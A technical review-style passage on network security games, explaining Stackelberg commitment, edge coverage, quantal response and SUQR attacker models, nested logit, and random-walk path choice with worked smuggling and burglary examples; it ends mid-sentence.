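# Boundedly Rational Attackers in Network Security Games: Attractiveness Parameters, Random-Walk Path Choice and the Defender's Non-Convex Problem

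## Security games on networks and the perfectly rational attacker

A network security game is a mathematical model in which a defender, such as a police force, places a few checkpoints on a graph, which is a set of points (nodes) joined by links (edges). An attacker then tries to get from a starting node to a target without meeting a checkpoint. The defender wants to keep the expected loss from successful attacks as low as possible, and the best placement depends on which route the attacker takes. Early work assumed that the attacker always finds the best route. Later models keep most of the parts of the rational game but assume a boundedly rational attacker, who makes mistakes, leans toward attractive places and picks roads partly at random.

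### Committing to a random schedule

In August 2007 the police at Los Angeles International Airport began to use ARMOR, a program that draws up random schedules for checkpoints on the roads into the airport, as Pita, Jain and colleagues describe in *Deployed ARMOR Protection*. The police have too few officers to watch every road all day. Suppose they can run two checkpoints between 8 and 11 in the morning. The program might put them on routes 1 and 2 on Monday and on routes 1 and 3 on Tuesday. An attacker who watches for a few weeks learns how often each road has a checkpoint, but can't tell where the next day's checkpoints will be, as they could with a fixed timetable.

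In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy, and a follower observes it and then responds. In a Stackelberg security game, the defender leads with a mixed strategy, which chooses among possible placements of protection with set probabilities. The attacker sees these probabilities before acting.

Committing first can help the leader, even though it gives information away. Pita and colleagues have a small example. With the leader's payoffs subtracted from 4, so that they read as losses, it looks like this:

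| | Follower plays C | Follower plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays A | leader loses 2, follower gains 1 | leader loses 0, follower gains 0 |
| Leader plays B | leader loses 3, follower gains 0 | leader loses 1, follower gains 2 |

If both players choose at the same time, the leader plays A, because the leader loses one less with A than with B whatever the follower does. The follower therefore plays C, and the leader loses 2. If the leader instead commits to B in advance, the follower plays D and the leader loses 1. Committing to a fair coin toss between A and B reduces the leader's average loss to 0.5. The follower still plays D, which gives the follower 1 on average, compared with 0.5 for C.

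All this assumes that the attacker watches the defender before attacking. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, note that surveillance costs money, that undercover officers are hard to spot, and that some attackers will attack without looking. The two sides then move simultaneously, which can call for a different defender strategy. For games in which the attacker hits one target, they prove that if a patrol that can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of that group, the best strategy to commit to is also an equilibrium strategy of the simultaneous game. The defender can then use that strategy whether or not the attacker watches. This no longer holds if the attacker can hit several targets at once.

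### Coverage and the budget

A mixed strategy over whole placements needs a probability for each placement, and Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues (2009), in *Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games*, count 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to assign 10 guards to 100 targets. Because the payoffs depend only on which target the attacker hits and whether that target is guarded, they use just one number per target, its coverage $x_t$, which is the probability that target $t$ is guarded.

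Korzhyk and colleagues show the conversion on three targets. One placement protects targets 1 and 2, another protects targets 2 and 3, and the defender uses each half the time. The coverages are then 0.5, 1 and 0.5. They add up to 2, which is the number of guards. In general the coverages cannot add up to more than a budget $b$:

$$\sum_t x_t \le b, \qquad 0 \le x_t \le 1.$$

The defender loses $L(t)$ if the attacker hits target $t$ when it is unprotected, and nothing if it is protected. If the attacker picks $t$ with probability $q_t(x)$, the defender's expected loss is the sum over targets of $q_t(x)\,L(t)\,(1-x_t)$.

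### From targets to routes

Many attackers have to travel to their target, and the defender can stop them on the way. Tsai, Yin and colleagues (2010), in *Urban Security*, set the Stackelberg game on a city's road network. Jain, Korzhyk and colleagues (2011), in *A Double Oracle Algorithm for Zero-Sum Security Games on Graphs*, applied the game to southern Mumbai, where the police had started scheduling checkpoints after the 2008 attacks. Their map has about 250 intersections and 600 streets. In their model, the attacker lands somewhere on the coast and heads for an economic or political centre.

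Smuggling can also be modelled as a security game on a network. *Scalable Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Models* (Wang, Perrault and colleagues, 2020) is motivated by wildlife and drug trafficking, where past seizures leave a record of the routes smugglers used. In the smuggling example in *Decision-Focused Learning in Network Interdiction Games* (Hartmann and Naghizadeh, 2026), the nodes are cities, and checkpoints and border patrols raise the risk on the links between them.

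The graph can also represent a computer network. Most large companies run Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (Ngo, 2026) treats the accounts, computers and groups in Active Directory as nodes, with an edge wherever control of one gives an intruder a way into another. The attacker's target is the Domain Admin, the account with full control. New edges appear by accident. For example, an administrator who signs in to an ordinary office computer can leave a password in its memory, which an intruder who controls that computer can use to gain more access. A company cannot fix thousands of such weaknesses, so it removes a few edges or plants a few honeypots, which are decoys that raise an alarm when an intruder touches them. Ngo models the honeypot problem as a Stackelberg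 game too, with one kind of attacker who can see the honeypots and another who cannot.

In the road version the attacker appears at one of several source nodes, with known probabilities, and follows a path to one of the targets. Coverage now belongs to edges: $x_e$ is the probability that edge $e$ has a checkpoint, and the $x_e$ together must stay within $b$. If every checkpoint stops whoever reaches it, and if the edges have their checkpoints independently of one another, the attacker gets through path $\alpha$ with probability

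$$\prod_{e \in \alpha} (1 - x_e).$$

An attacker who crosses three roads in a row, each with coverage 0.2, gets through with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, so long routes are risky even when each road is fairly safe.

The independence assumption would hold exactly if the defender decided separately for each edge, at random and with a set probability for each, whether to place a checkpoint there. The number of checkpoints would then change from day to day, and the budget would hold only on average, which is how Wang (2020), in *Balance Between Scalability and Optimality in Network Security Games*, states it. A police force with exactly two checkpoints can't work this way, because placing one on a road leaves only one for the other roads.

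A small graph from Jain and colleagues' Mumbai paper illustrates the size of the error. Three parallel roads lead from the source to a first target, one more road leads on to a second, and the defender has two checkpoints. Each parallel road has coverage 0.6 and the last road has 0.2. An attacker bound for the second target takes one parallel road and then the last one. The product formula puts the chance of capture at 1 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.68. With exactly two checkpoints, and the three parallel roads treated alike, the true chance is 11/15, or about 0.73, so the formula slightly underestimates it here. An older approximation adds the coverages along the route and gives 0.80, which is more than any schedule with these coverages can achieve against an attacker who picks a parallel road at random. Jain and colleagues prove that a defence computed with the additive approximation can be arbitrarily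 worse than the best one.

The models of erring attackers mostly use the product. With $L(\alpha)$ for the loss at the target where path $\alpha$ ends, and $q_\alpha(x)$ for the probability that the attacker takes that path when the coverage is $x$, the defender's expected loss is

$$\text{Loss}(x) = \sum_{\alpha} q_\alpha(x)\, L(\alpha) \prod_{e \in \alpha} (1 - x_e).$$

The sum runs over every path from a source to a target. A capture counts as zero loss, though we could easily add a term for any loss or gain from it. The attacker's behaviour enters only through $q_\alpha(x)$, so to complete the model we have to specify the $q_\alpha$ and whether they change with the coverage.

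*Tackling Stackelberg Network Interdiction against a Boundedly Rational Adversary* (Mai, Bose and colleagues, 2023) studies another version of the game, in which the defender protects certain critical nodes and the attacker may cross several of them on the way to a destination. The defender's payoff is then a sum over critical nodes, each weighted by the probability that the attacker passes through it. The defender also has different kinds of resource, each with its own budget and its own set of nodes.

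### The attacker who never errs

The classical model of $q_\alpha$ assumes a perfectly rational attacker, who knows the coverage of every edge and takes the path with the highest expected payoff, called a best response. If reaching the target at the end of path $\alpha$ is worth $U(\alpha)$ and capture is worth nothing, the attacker takes the path that maximises $U(\alpha)\prod_{e\in\alpha}(1-x_e)$. From a given source, that path has probability 1 and all others have probability 0.

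The attacker's problem is easy to solve. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the safest route to a given target is the shortest route when each edge has length $-\log(1-x_e)$, which a standard shortest-path algorithm can find. The attacker finds this route for each target and compares the results.

The defender's problem is harder than the attacker's because the attacker's best response changes whenever the coverage does, and finding the best defence is NP-hard in general. Jain and colleagues note that a graph with 20 nodes, all linked to one another, has about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ paths without loops, and that 5 checkpoints can be placed on it in about 2 billion ways. Their algorithm for Mumbai starts with a few placements and routes, solves that small game, adds each side's best response to the other's strategy, and repeats until neither side can improve.

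In one example, a source has two roads, one to target A and one to target B, and the defender has a single checkpoint to divide between them. A smuggler earns 6 for reaching A and 4 for reaching B. The defender loses 10 if the smuggler reaches A and 2 if the smuggler reaches B.

| Coverage of the road to A | Coverage of the road to B | Smuggler's expected payoff from A | Smuggler's expected payoff from B | Route taken | Defender's expected loss |
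|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 0.41 | 2.46 | 2.36 | A | 4.10 |
| 0.61 | 0.39 | 2.34 | 2.44 | B | 1.22 |

The whole attack moves from A to B when coverage on the road to A reaches exactly 0.60. Shifting two hundredths of a checkpoint to that road, across this threshold, cuts the expected loss by 70 per cent. Below the threshold, the loss is above 4. Beyond it, each further hundredth on A takes protection away from B and adds 0.02 to the loss, so the best defence is right at the threshold.

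If the game were zero-sum, so that each of the smuggler's gains was an equal loss to the defender, the smuggler would still switch routes, but the defender's loss would barely change, from 2.46 to 2.44. Jain and colleagues' Mumbai game is zero-sum, but Korzhyk and colleagues note that the deployed security games are not.

A defender at 0.61 depends on knowing the smuggler's payoffs precisely. If A is worth 6.3 to the smuggler rather than 6, the route through A yields 2.46 against 2.44 for B. The smuggler then takes A, so a 5 per cent error in one payoff raises the defender's loss from 1.22 to 3.9. The same can happen if the defender has the payoffs right but the smuggler slightly misjudges the odds.

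Other Stackelberg games have the same problem as this example. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, fix the follower's payoffs and draw the leader's at random. They prove that, with probability one, the leader's best commitment is either a single fixed action or unstable, meaning that the follower has another equally good reply that leaves the leader worse off. The theorem is about payoff tables with no special structure, so it does not strictly cover security games, which have a good deal of structure. The smuggler example with two roads nevertheless has the same instability.

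### Why modellers wanted an attacker who errs

One remedy is to plan for the worst choice the attacker might plausibly make. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2023) lets the follower choose any action within some margin of the best one, and assumes that the follower picks whichever of these hurts the leader most. In the smuggling example, a margin of 0.2 raises the coverage of A to 0.62 and the loss to 1.24, compared with a loss of 1.20 at the edge. The added loss is small, and the method needs very little knowledge of the attacker. But it treats all mistakes within the margin as equally worth guarding against, however small they are, and rules out any beyond it. A road network may have hundreds of routes inside the margin, and planning for the worst of them could waste a lot of checkpoints.

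Wang and colleagues observe that real attackers often behave quite differently from the rational prediction, and that models fitted to data have done much better in the field. The rational model is also hard to fit to data. It gives probability zero to every route except the best, so a single seizure on the second-best road contradicts it. An attacker who usually avoids large mistakes but often makes small ones seems more believable. At a coverage of 0.59 or 0.61, A and B are almost equally attractive to the smuggler, so a sensible forecast is near an even split. With an exactly even split, the defender's expected loss is 2.64 at the first coverage and 2.56 at the second, and the sudden jump in loss disappears. The standard way to model such an attacker is quantal response, which uses the logit rule from economics to turn payoffs into probabilities. It also keeps the rational attacker as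 a limiting case. Mai and colleagues prove, for their version of the network game, that the attacker's expected payoff approaches that of the best path as the noise in the rule shrinks to zero.

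## Quantal response and attractiveness scores

Under quantal response the attacker may choose any of the available options, but is more likely to choose one with a higher payoff. If $u_i$ is the attacker's expected payoff from option $i$, given the coverage, the logit rule gives that option the probability

$$q_i = \frac{e^{\lambda u_i}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda u_j}}.$$

Here $\lambda$, the rationality parameter, is zero or positive. The exponential turns each payoff into a positive weight, even if the payoff is negative, and dividing by the sum of the weights makes the probabilities add up to 1. The odds between two options depend only on the difference between their payoffs:

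$$\frac{q_i}{q_j} = e^{\lambda (u_i - u_j)}.$$

However bad a route is, its probability never falls to zero.

### Where the logit rule comes from

Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, trace quantal response back to psychology experiments in which people compared the strength of two lights or two sounds. Their answers became more random as the difference shrank. A rule from the mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce makes the probability of each answer proportional to its intensity. Applied to payoffs of 1 and 2, it gives probabilities of 33 and 67 per cent. But it doesn't work for negative payoffs, and adding 10 to both payoffs changes the probabilities to 48 and 52 per cent, although the second option is still better by exactly 1. The logit rule works for negative payoffs, and its probabilities don't change when the same amount is added to every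 payoff.

Economists began using the logit rule for individual decisions, such as which route to take to work, largely because of Daniel McFadden's work in the 1970s on discrete choice, the statistical study of choices from a fixed list. In this theory, each option is worth its measurable payoff plus a random term that the modeller can't see, and the chooser always takes the option worth the most. If the random terms are independent and all follow the same extreme value distribution (a bell-like curve with one long tail), the choice probabilities are exactly those of the logit rule. Mai and Sinha (2022), in *Choices Are Not Independent*, describe quantal response as the simplest model in this family.

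The same formula can therefore describe a smuggler who misjudges the roads or one who judges them perfectly but has private reasons for preferring one, such as a cousin in a border town, and the defender's forecast is the same in both cases. Goeree and colleagues note that economists usually have the second kind of smuggler in mind.

Some economists have objected that quantal response can fit any behaviour, which would make it useless for prediction. Goeree and colleagues show that this depends on the conditions placed on the random terms. Suppose option 1 is worth 1, option 2 is worth 2, and the random term for option 2 is always zero. If the random term for option 1 is +2 nine times out of ten and −18 otherwise, it averages zero, yet the chooser takes the worse option 90 per cent of the time. They answer that this cannot happen if the random terms are independent and share one distribution,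 because the better of two options must then get at least half of the choices. Almost all applied work makes that assumption.

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, brought these models into game theory. In their equilibrium, every player chooses with error and expects the others to do the same. In a Stackelberg security game, the defender computes a coverage without error and commits to it, and only the attacker follows the logit rule.

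### The rationality parameter

At $\lambda = 0$ every weight equals 1, so the attacker picks uniformly at random. As $\lambda$ goes to infinity, the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1, and the attacker becomes perfectly rational, as in the classical model. The smuggler with two roads is an example for values of $\lambda$ in between. The smuggler gains 6 by reaching A and 4 by reaching B, while the defender loses 10 at A and 2 at B.

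| $\lambda$ | Chance of A when its road has coverage 0.59 | Chance of A when its road has coverage 0.61 | Defender's expected loss at 0.59 | Defender's expected loss at 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 2.64 | 2.56 |
| 1 | 52% | 48% | 2.71 | 2.49 |
| 10 | 73% | 27% | 3.31 | 1.94 |
| 50 | 99% | 1% | 4.08 | 1.24 |
| infinity | 100% | 0% | 4.10 | 1.22 |

The loss changes smoothly with coverage at every finite $\lambda$, but at $\lambda = 50$ it changes so steeply that the defender again relies on a precise threshold.

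The meaning of a value of $\lambda$ depends on the scale of the payoffs, because doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling $\lambda$. In *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013) had people attack targets in an online game with payoffs between −10 and 10. They estimated $\lambda$ at 0.77 for paid online workers and 0.91 for security intelligence experts, so one extra point of payoff multiplied the odds of an attack by about 2.2 for the workers and 2.5 for the experts. With payoffs ten times as large, the same choices would give estimates of 0.077 and 0.091.

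When options tie, the defender's loss against a logit attacker may not approach the classical value as $\lambda$ grows. At a coverage of exactly 0.60 on the road to A, both roads are worth 2.4 to the smuggler. The classical model assumes that an indifferent attacker does what suits the defender, which here means taking B, for a loss of 1.20. A logit attacker is equally likely to take either road at every $\lambda$, and the loss is 2.60. Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026) prove in general, in *Beyond Best Response*, that as $\lambda$ grows, the loss from a fixed commitment tends to the average over the tied options, not the smallest loss among them. They calculate the gap for two computer networks in which a defender places decoys. The classical figure understates the loss by about half a point in one network and about seventeen points in the other.

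The usual reply, that the defender can break the tie by moving slightly past the threshold, works against a perfectly rational attacker, but at 0.61 a smuggler with $\lambda = 10$ still takes the road to A 27 per cent of the time. A more rational attacker is not always worse for the defender. In the games that Rahman and colleagues solve, the defender's lowest achievable loss peaks at a $\lambda$ of about 0.5, then falls towards the classical value as $\lambda$ rises.

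### A fitted score in place of the payoff

Quantal response allows for mistakes, but it still needs the attacker's true payoffs, and it assumes that the attacker weighs them by their probabilities. Nguyen and colleagues kept the logit rule and dropped the second assumption. Players in their game saw eight targets, modelled on the terminals of Los Angeles airport, with three guards to protect them. For each target $t$ the screen showed the coverage $x_t$, the reward $R_t$ for hitting it unguarded and the penalty $P_t$ (a negative number) for hitting it guarded. The expected payoff is $x_t P_t + (1-x_t) R_t$. Nguyen and colleagues replaced it with a weighted sum,

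$$w_1 x_t + w_2 R_t + w_3 P_t,$$

and estimated the weights from the choices of 33 people. They called the result subjective utility quantal response, or SUQR. The rationality parameter drops out, because the formula contains only the products $\lambda w_1$, $\lambda w_2$ and $\lambda w_3$, so they set $\lambda$ to 1. An attacker who chooses more decisively simply has larger weights all round.

The estimated weights are −9.85 for coverage, 0.37 for reward and 0.15 for penalty. Ten percentage points of extra coverage lower any target's score by 0.985, about as much as cutting its reward by 2.7 points. The effect of coverage on the attacker's expected payoff, however, is proportional to the gap between reward and penalty. The same ten points lower that payoff by 1.0 at a target with reward 9 and penalty −1, but by only 0.3 at a target with reward 2 and penalty −1.

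Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that adding a probability to a sum of money is unconventional, but suggest that people may rely on simple rules of thumb when they compare targets. Their main argument for SUQR is that it predicts better. They tested both models on 100 other payoff tables, and the observed choices were statistically consistent with SUQR in 51 per cent of them, against 8 per cent for quantal response with expected payoffs. SUQR has more weights to adjust, but that can't explain the gap, since the test tables weren't used for fitting. A version with two further weights, for the defender's payoffs, did slightly worse, at 44 per cent.

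Later papers write the model in a more general form:

$$q_t(x) = \frac{e^{-\omega x_t + \Phi(t)}}{\sum_{t'} e^{-\omega x_{t'} + \Phi(t')}}.$$

The coverage weight $\omega$ is positive and measures how strongly coverage deters the attacker. Wang and colleagues call this weight risk aversion. The attractiveness $\Phi(t)$ combines everything else that draws the attacker to target $t$. In the airport game, $\omega$ is 9.85 and $\Phi(t)$ is $0.37 R_t + 0.15 P_t$.

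Attractiveness need not include a payoff. Perrault, Wilder and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games*, use poaching as their example. A park authority doesn't know what a snare in a given valley is worth to a poacher, but rangers find the snares and know the number of animals there and the distance to the edge of the park. Perrault and colleagues let $\Phi$ be any function of such features, including a neural network, and fit it to the places where poachers have struck. Models of this kind have used around 20 features for each target.

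This makes the model much easier to apply but weakens its link to rational choice. When choices depend on expected payoffs, the attacker stops making errors as $\lambda$ becomes large. Scaling up all the SUQR weights instead makes the attacker always pick the target with the highest score, which may be one that no rational attacker would choose.

### What one unit of attractiveness means

If two targets have attractiveness 1 and 0 and neither is covered, their weights are $e^1$, or 2.72, and $e^0$, or 1, so the first target draws 2.72/3.72 of the attacks, or 73 per cent. If the coverage weight is 4 and the defender covers the first target with probability 0.5 and the second with 0.2, the scores become 1 − 4 × 0.5 = −1 and 0 − 4 × 0.2 = −0.8, and the first target's share falls to 45 per cent.

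| Coverage of the first target | Coverage of the second target | Scores | Share of attacks on the first target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 and 0 | 73% |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | −1 and −0.8 | 45% |
| 1 | 0 | −3 and 0 | 5% |

The second row converts attractiveness into coverage, a unit that a police officer could use. An extra 0.25 of coverage exactly cancels one unit of attractiveness, and in general the coverage needed is $1/\omega$. With the weights from the airport game, 0.10 is enough. Without any coverage, a lead of one unit in attractiveness multiplies the odds of an attack by $e$, about 2.7, whatever the coverage weight.

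In the last row, the model oddly has 5 per cent of attackers choosing the first target, even though the defender always guards it and an attack there is bound to fail. A coverage weight of 9.85 would reduce that share to about one in 7,000.

The forecast depends only on differences in attractiveness. Adding the same constant $c$ to every $\Phi(t)$ multiplies every weight by $e^c$, which cancels from the numerator and denominator. Scores of 101 and 100 therefore give the same forecast as 1 and 0, and we could not tell them apart with any amount of data on where attackers strike. A score of 3 for one target means nothing without the scores of the other targets.

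The same cancellation applies to coverage. If the defender gained enough officers to add 0.1 of coverage everywhere, the attacks would be distributed as before, but more of them would fail. The formula divides up a fixed number of attacks and does not predict how many there will be. A modeller who expects protection to deter some people entirely has to add "stay at home" to the list of options, with its own score.

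### Near-duplicates

The odds that an attacker chooses one target over another depend only on the coverage and attractiveness of those two. Choice theorists call this property the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and it causes problems when some of the options are nearly the same.

Suppose a smuggler can cross a river by a bridge or from a ferry pier, and the two have equal scores, so each draws half of the crossings. The ferry company then opens a second pier a hundred metres from the first, with the same score. The logit rule now gives a third to each, so the bridge loses a third of its traffic. But a smuggler who preferred the bridge to the ferry has no reason to switch because of the new pier. We would expect shares closer to a half for the bridge and a quarter for each pier.

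Rahman and colleagues have a similar case in one of their networks, which contains three copies of a server with the same flaw. Their logit model makes the combined probability of an attack on the copies three times that of an attack on a single server of the same value. Whether a real intruder would favor the copies this much depends on whether the intruder sees them as three opportunities or one.

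The reply from Mai and Sinha is to group similar targets into nests. The attacker first picks a nest and then a target inside it. They have in mind a large forest with thousands of possible places to poach, where a poacher would plausibly settle on a part of the forest before looking for a particular spot. If $u_j$ is the score of target $j$ and $W_n$ is the sum of $e^{u_j}$ over the targets in nest $n$, the probability of attacking target $j$ in nest $n$ is

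$$q_j = \frac{W_n^{\sigma_n}}{\sum_{n'} W_{n'}^{\sigma_{n'}}} \cdot \frac{e^{u_j}}{W_n}.$$

The second factor is the ordinary logit rule inside the nest. The first gives the nest's share, and the number $\sigma_n$, between 0 and 1, controls how much that share grows when the nest gains members. At $\sigma_n = 1$ in every nest the formula reduces to plain quantal response. Putting the two piers in one nest and the bridge in another gives the following shares, without coverage and then with coverage of 0.5 on the first pier and a coverage weight of 4:

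| $\sigma$ for the piers | Coverage | Bridge | First pier | Second pier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain logit) | none | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 (plain logit) | 0.5 on first pier | 47% | 6% | 47% |
| 0.5 | none | 41% | 29% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 on first pier | 48% | 6% | 45% |
| 0 | none | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 0 | 0.5 on first pier | 50% | 6% | 44% |

The difference matters most to a defender who wants to know where the smugglers will go next. Under the plain rule, half of those who give up on the first pier move to the bridge. At $\sigma = 0.5$ about 30 per cent do, and the rest walk a hundred metres to the other pier. A value of 0 is too low, because the piers then keep half of the traffic even if the defender guards both every day.

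Mai and Sinha generated random games with $\sigma$ between 0.5 and 1 and compared a defence that allowed for the nests with one that assumed plain quantal response. The plain defence did markedly worse. Because their simulated attackers follow the nested rule, the experiment measures how much a defender loses by ignoring nests that exist, but it doesn't test whether real attackers choose this way. The modeller must also choose the groups, which cannot overlap. That is reasonable for parts of a forest but awkward for routes, since one route can share its first half with a second route and its last half with a third.

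The nested rule also makes the defender's calculation harder. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge the independence problem but keep the plain rule because it is standard in security games and its simple formula is easy to optimise.

### Targets and the places on the way to them

The scores so far have applied only to targets. On a network, Wang and colleagues score every node, including junctions where there is nothing to attack. They describe $\Phi(v)$ as how strongly node $v$ attracts the attacker, who uses SUQR at each step to choose among the roads leading out of the current node.

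A target's attractiveness reflects what the attacker hopes to gain there, while a junction's may come from a good road surface, a lack of cameras, or a rich target two towns further on. Wang and colleagues compute the scores with a graph neural network, which passes information from node to node along the edges, so a distant target can raise the scores of the junctions that lead to it. The defender loses nothing when a smuggler drives through a junction, but the junction's score still matters because it affects which targets the smuggler reaches.

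In the earlier formulas a target competes with all the other targets, but in a random walk a node competes only with the other nodes the attacker could move to next. If one junction scores 1 and the only alternative scores 0, with no coverage on either road, the attacker goes to the first with probability 73 per cent. If the first junction is the only one the attacker can move to, the attacker goes there whatever its score. A target with a very high score may draw few attacks if the roads to it start from junctions where other exits look better.

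### Attractiveness in criminology

Criminologists used the word "attractiveness" before security games did, and some of them also used McFadden's theory. Bernasco and Nieuwbeerta (2005), in *How do residential burglars select target areas?*, introduced discrete choice models to the study of where criminals strike, and asked whether burglars prefer areas that are affluent, easy to reach and poorly guarded. Vandeviver and Bernasco, in *Location, Location, Location*, later fitted a logit model to 679 burglaries in Ghent, Belgium, with about 138,000 homes as possible targets and features of both the house and its neighbourhood as predictors. Their model is close to SUQR, since it also computes a score from measurable features and uses a logit rule to turn scores into choice probabilities.

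Short, D'Orsogna and colleagues (2008), in *A Statistical Model of Criminal Behavior*, used attractiveness differently, to explain why burglaries cluster in hotspots. Their burglars wander over a grid of houses. At each moment a burglar either breaks into the current house or moves to a neighbouring one. The attractiveness $A_s$ of house $s$ is the rate at which a burglar standing there breaks in, and a burglar who moves on from house $s$ goes to the neighbour $n$ with probability

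$$q_{s \to n} = \frac{A_n}{\sum_{s'} A_{s'}},$$

where the sum runs over all the neighbours of $s$. They chose a random walk because burglars mostly search close to the places they visit anyway, such as home and work, and the urge to stay close often outweighs the better pickings further away.

Attractiveness in this model has a fixed part and a part that changes. Every burglary raises the attractiveness of the house, some of the increase spreads to the houses around it, and all of it fades with time. This reflects findings that real burglars tend to return to houses they know and to houses nearby. In one simulation an average house has an attractiveness of about 0.19 per day, and a burglary adds 0.56. The probability that a burglar next door, with four houses to choose from, moves to the burgled house then rises from 25 to 57 per cent. Depending on the settings, the simulated town develops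 stable hotspots, shifting ones or none. These patterns look like those in real cities, but Short and colleagues had not compared them with crime figures, and their model contains no police.

The movement rule is Luce's ratio rule, so this attractiveness has a true zero, and doubling it everywhere doesn't change the probabilities of the burglar's next step. Taking its logarithm puts it on the SUQR scale, since $A_n = e^{\ln A_n}$. In the example, the burgled house leads the others by about 1.4 units of $\Phi$. But $A_s$ also determines how often burglaries happen, whereas $\Phi$ determines only how they are distributed among places.

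Work on opportunistic crime, such as bag-snatching on public transport, combined the two approaches. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, in *Defending Against Opportunistic Criminals*, call the Stackelberg security game ill-suited to such crime because it assumes a strategic attacker with ample resources. *Modeling Crime diffusion and crime suppression on transportation networks* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2013) applies Short and colleagues' biased movement to thieves on a metro line and adds a police patrol that commits to a random schedule. Here a station's attractiveness is the probability that an attempted theft there succeeds. The thief values a station at its attractiveness times the believed chance that no police are present, divided by the time it takes to strike there. He picks each station with probability proportional to its value raised to the power $\lambda$.

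In the experiments, station $i$ has an attractiveness of $0.05(i+1)$, so the first three stations have 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20. A thief at the first station needs one, two and three time steps respectively to strike at them. If the thief expects no police and $\lambda$ is 1, the probabilities for the next strike are 41, 31 and 28 per cent. The most attractive station is the least likely target because it is furthest away. If the thief thinks there is an even chance of meeting police at the first station, the probability of a strike there falls to 26 per cent.

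In this model coverage multiplies the attractiveness, as it would in an expected payoff, whereas SUQR subtracts coverage from the score. *Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games* tests both approaches on people playing such a game, and there too SUQR models predict the players' choices considerably better than plain quantal response.

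## Choosing a whole path or one step at a time

The logit rule needs a list of options. For an attacker on a road network, these could be whole routes from a source to a target, or only the roads that leave the current junction. Researchers have built both kinds of model, and the two can give different forecasts from the same scores.

### Logit over listed routes

Rong Yang and colleagues applied quantal response to whole routes in 2012. Yang (2014), in *Human Adversaries in Security Games*, describes a basic version and a version with heuristics, which are rules of thumb for judging a route. People can hardly work out the best route through a guarded network in their heads, so they probably fall back on such rules. The 2012 model allowed for only one checkpoint, on small networks. Ford, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Beware the Soothsayer*, extended it to several checkpoints and added a SUQR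 version. In their fullest model, the attacker takes route $\alpha$ with probability

$$q_\alpha(x) = \frac{e^{S(\alpha)}}{\sum_{\alpha'} e^{S(\alpha')}}, \qquad S(\alpha) = w_1\, p_\alpha(x) + w_2 R_\alpha + w_3 |\alpha| + w_4 D_\alpha.$$

Here $p_\alpha(x)$ is the probability that the route meets a checkpoint, $R_\alpha$ is the reward at its target, $|\alpha|$ is its number of edges, and $D_\alpha$ is the largest number of edges meeting at any node on the route. Ford and colleagues compute $p_\alpha$ by adding up the probabilities of all the checkpoint placements that block the route, so they don't need to assume that checkpoints on different roads are independent.

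Suppose the attacker's weights are −4 for the probability of capture, 0.3 for reward and −0.5 for each edge, with $D_\alpha$ left out. Two routes lead to a target worth 8. The first has three edges and a 40 per cent risk of capture, so its score is −1.6 + 2.4 − 1.5 = −0.7. The second has six edges and a 20 per cent risk, so its score is −0.8 + 2.4 − 3 = −1.4. The attacker takes the shorter, riskier route about two times in three.

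The sum in the denominator runs over every route, and even a modest network has far too many to list. Modellers usually list a few plausible ones, which gives all the others a probability of zero. A defender who optimises against this model will take checkpoints away from roads that only unlisted routes use, and the computed loss will leave out any attacker who goes that way.

Transport researchers have the same problem when they model ordinary drivers. In *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior*, Zimmermann and Frejinger (2019) simulated drivers on a small network with 15 routes, setting the weight on travel time to −2.00. They then tried to recover that weight from the simulated trips, using route lists of different lengths.

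| Routes on the list | Estimated weight on travel time |
|---|---|
| 5 | 3.35 |
| 8 | 2.00 |
| 12 | −2.06 |
| 15 | −2.15 |

The estimates from the two short lists have the wrong sign, implying that drivers prefer longer journeys. Some of the missing routes were popular, and Zimmermann and Frejinger added a missing route to the list only for the drivers who took it, so everyone in the data who had such a route on their list chose it, however slow it was. A list that is too long seems to distort the estimates less. When the simulated drivers considered only 12 routes, the model with all 15 still gave a weight of −2.04. *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories* (2026) names the need for a list, and the sensitivity of the estimates to it, as the two persistent problems of models of choice among whole routes.

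### Walks that ignore or follow the checkpoints

A random walk needs only a probability for each road out of each junction, not a list of routes. *Optimal Interdiction of Unreactive Markovian Evaders* (Gutfraind, Hagberg and Pan, 2009) gives the example of bank robbers fleeing while the police set up roadblocks. The robbers may not know about the roadblocks, or may hope to outrun the police, and they have no time to work out the best way to their hideout. At node $u$ they move to node $v$ with a fixed probability $M_{uv}$, whatever the defender does. This attacker is unreactive because the route probabilities $q_\alpha$ don't depend on the coverage. The same mathematics applies to flows with no intentions, such as internet traffic that the defender wants to inspect.

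Fixed probabilities suit a single getaway or a hidden detector better than a smuggling ring. A ring that keeps losing loads on one road will presumably stop using it, but in the model the share of loads sent there stays the same. Gutfraind and colleagues can vary the attackers in another way, by mixing several types, each with a set probability and its own sources, target and table of moves.

In Gutfraind, Hagberg and colleagues (2010), in *Interdiction of a Markovian Evader*, the walk does react. Each road has a cost $C_{uv}$, which a checkpoint raises. If $c(v)$ is the cost of the cheapest route from $v$ to the target, the attacker moves from $u$ to $v$ with probability

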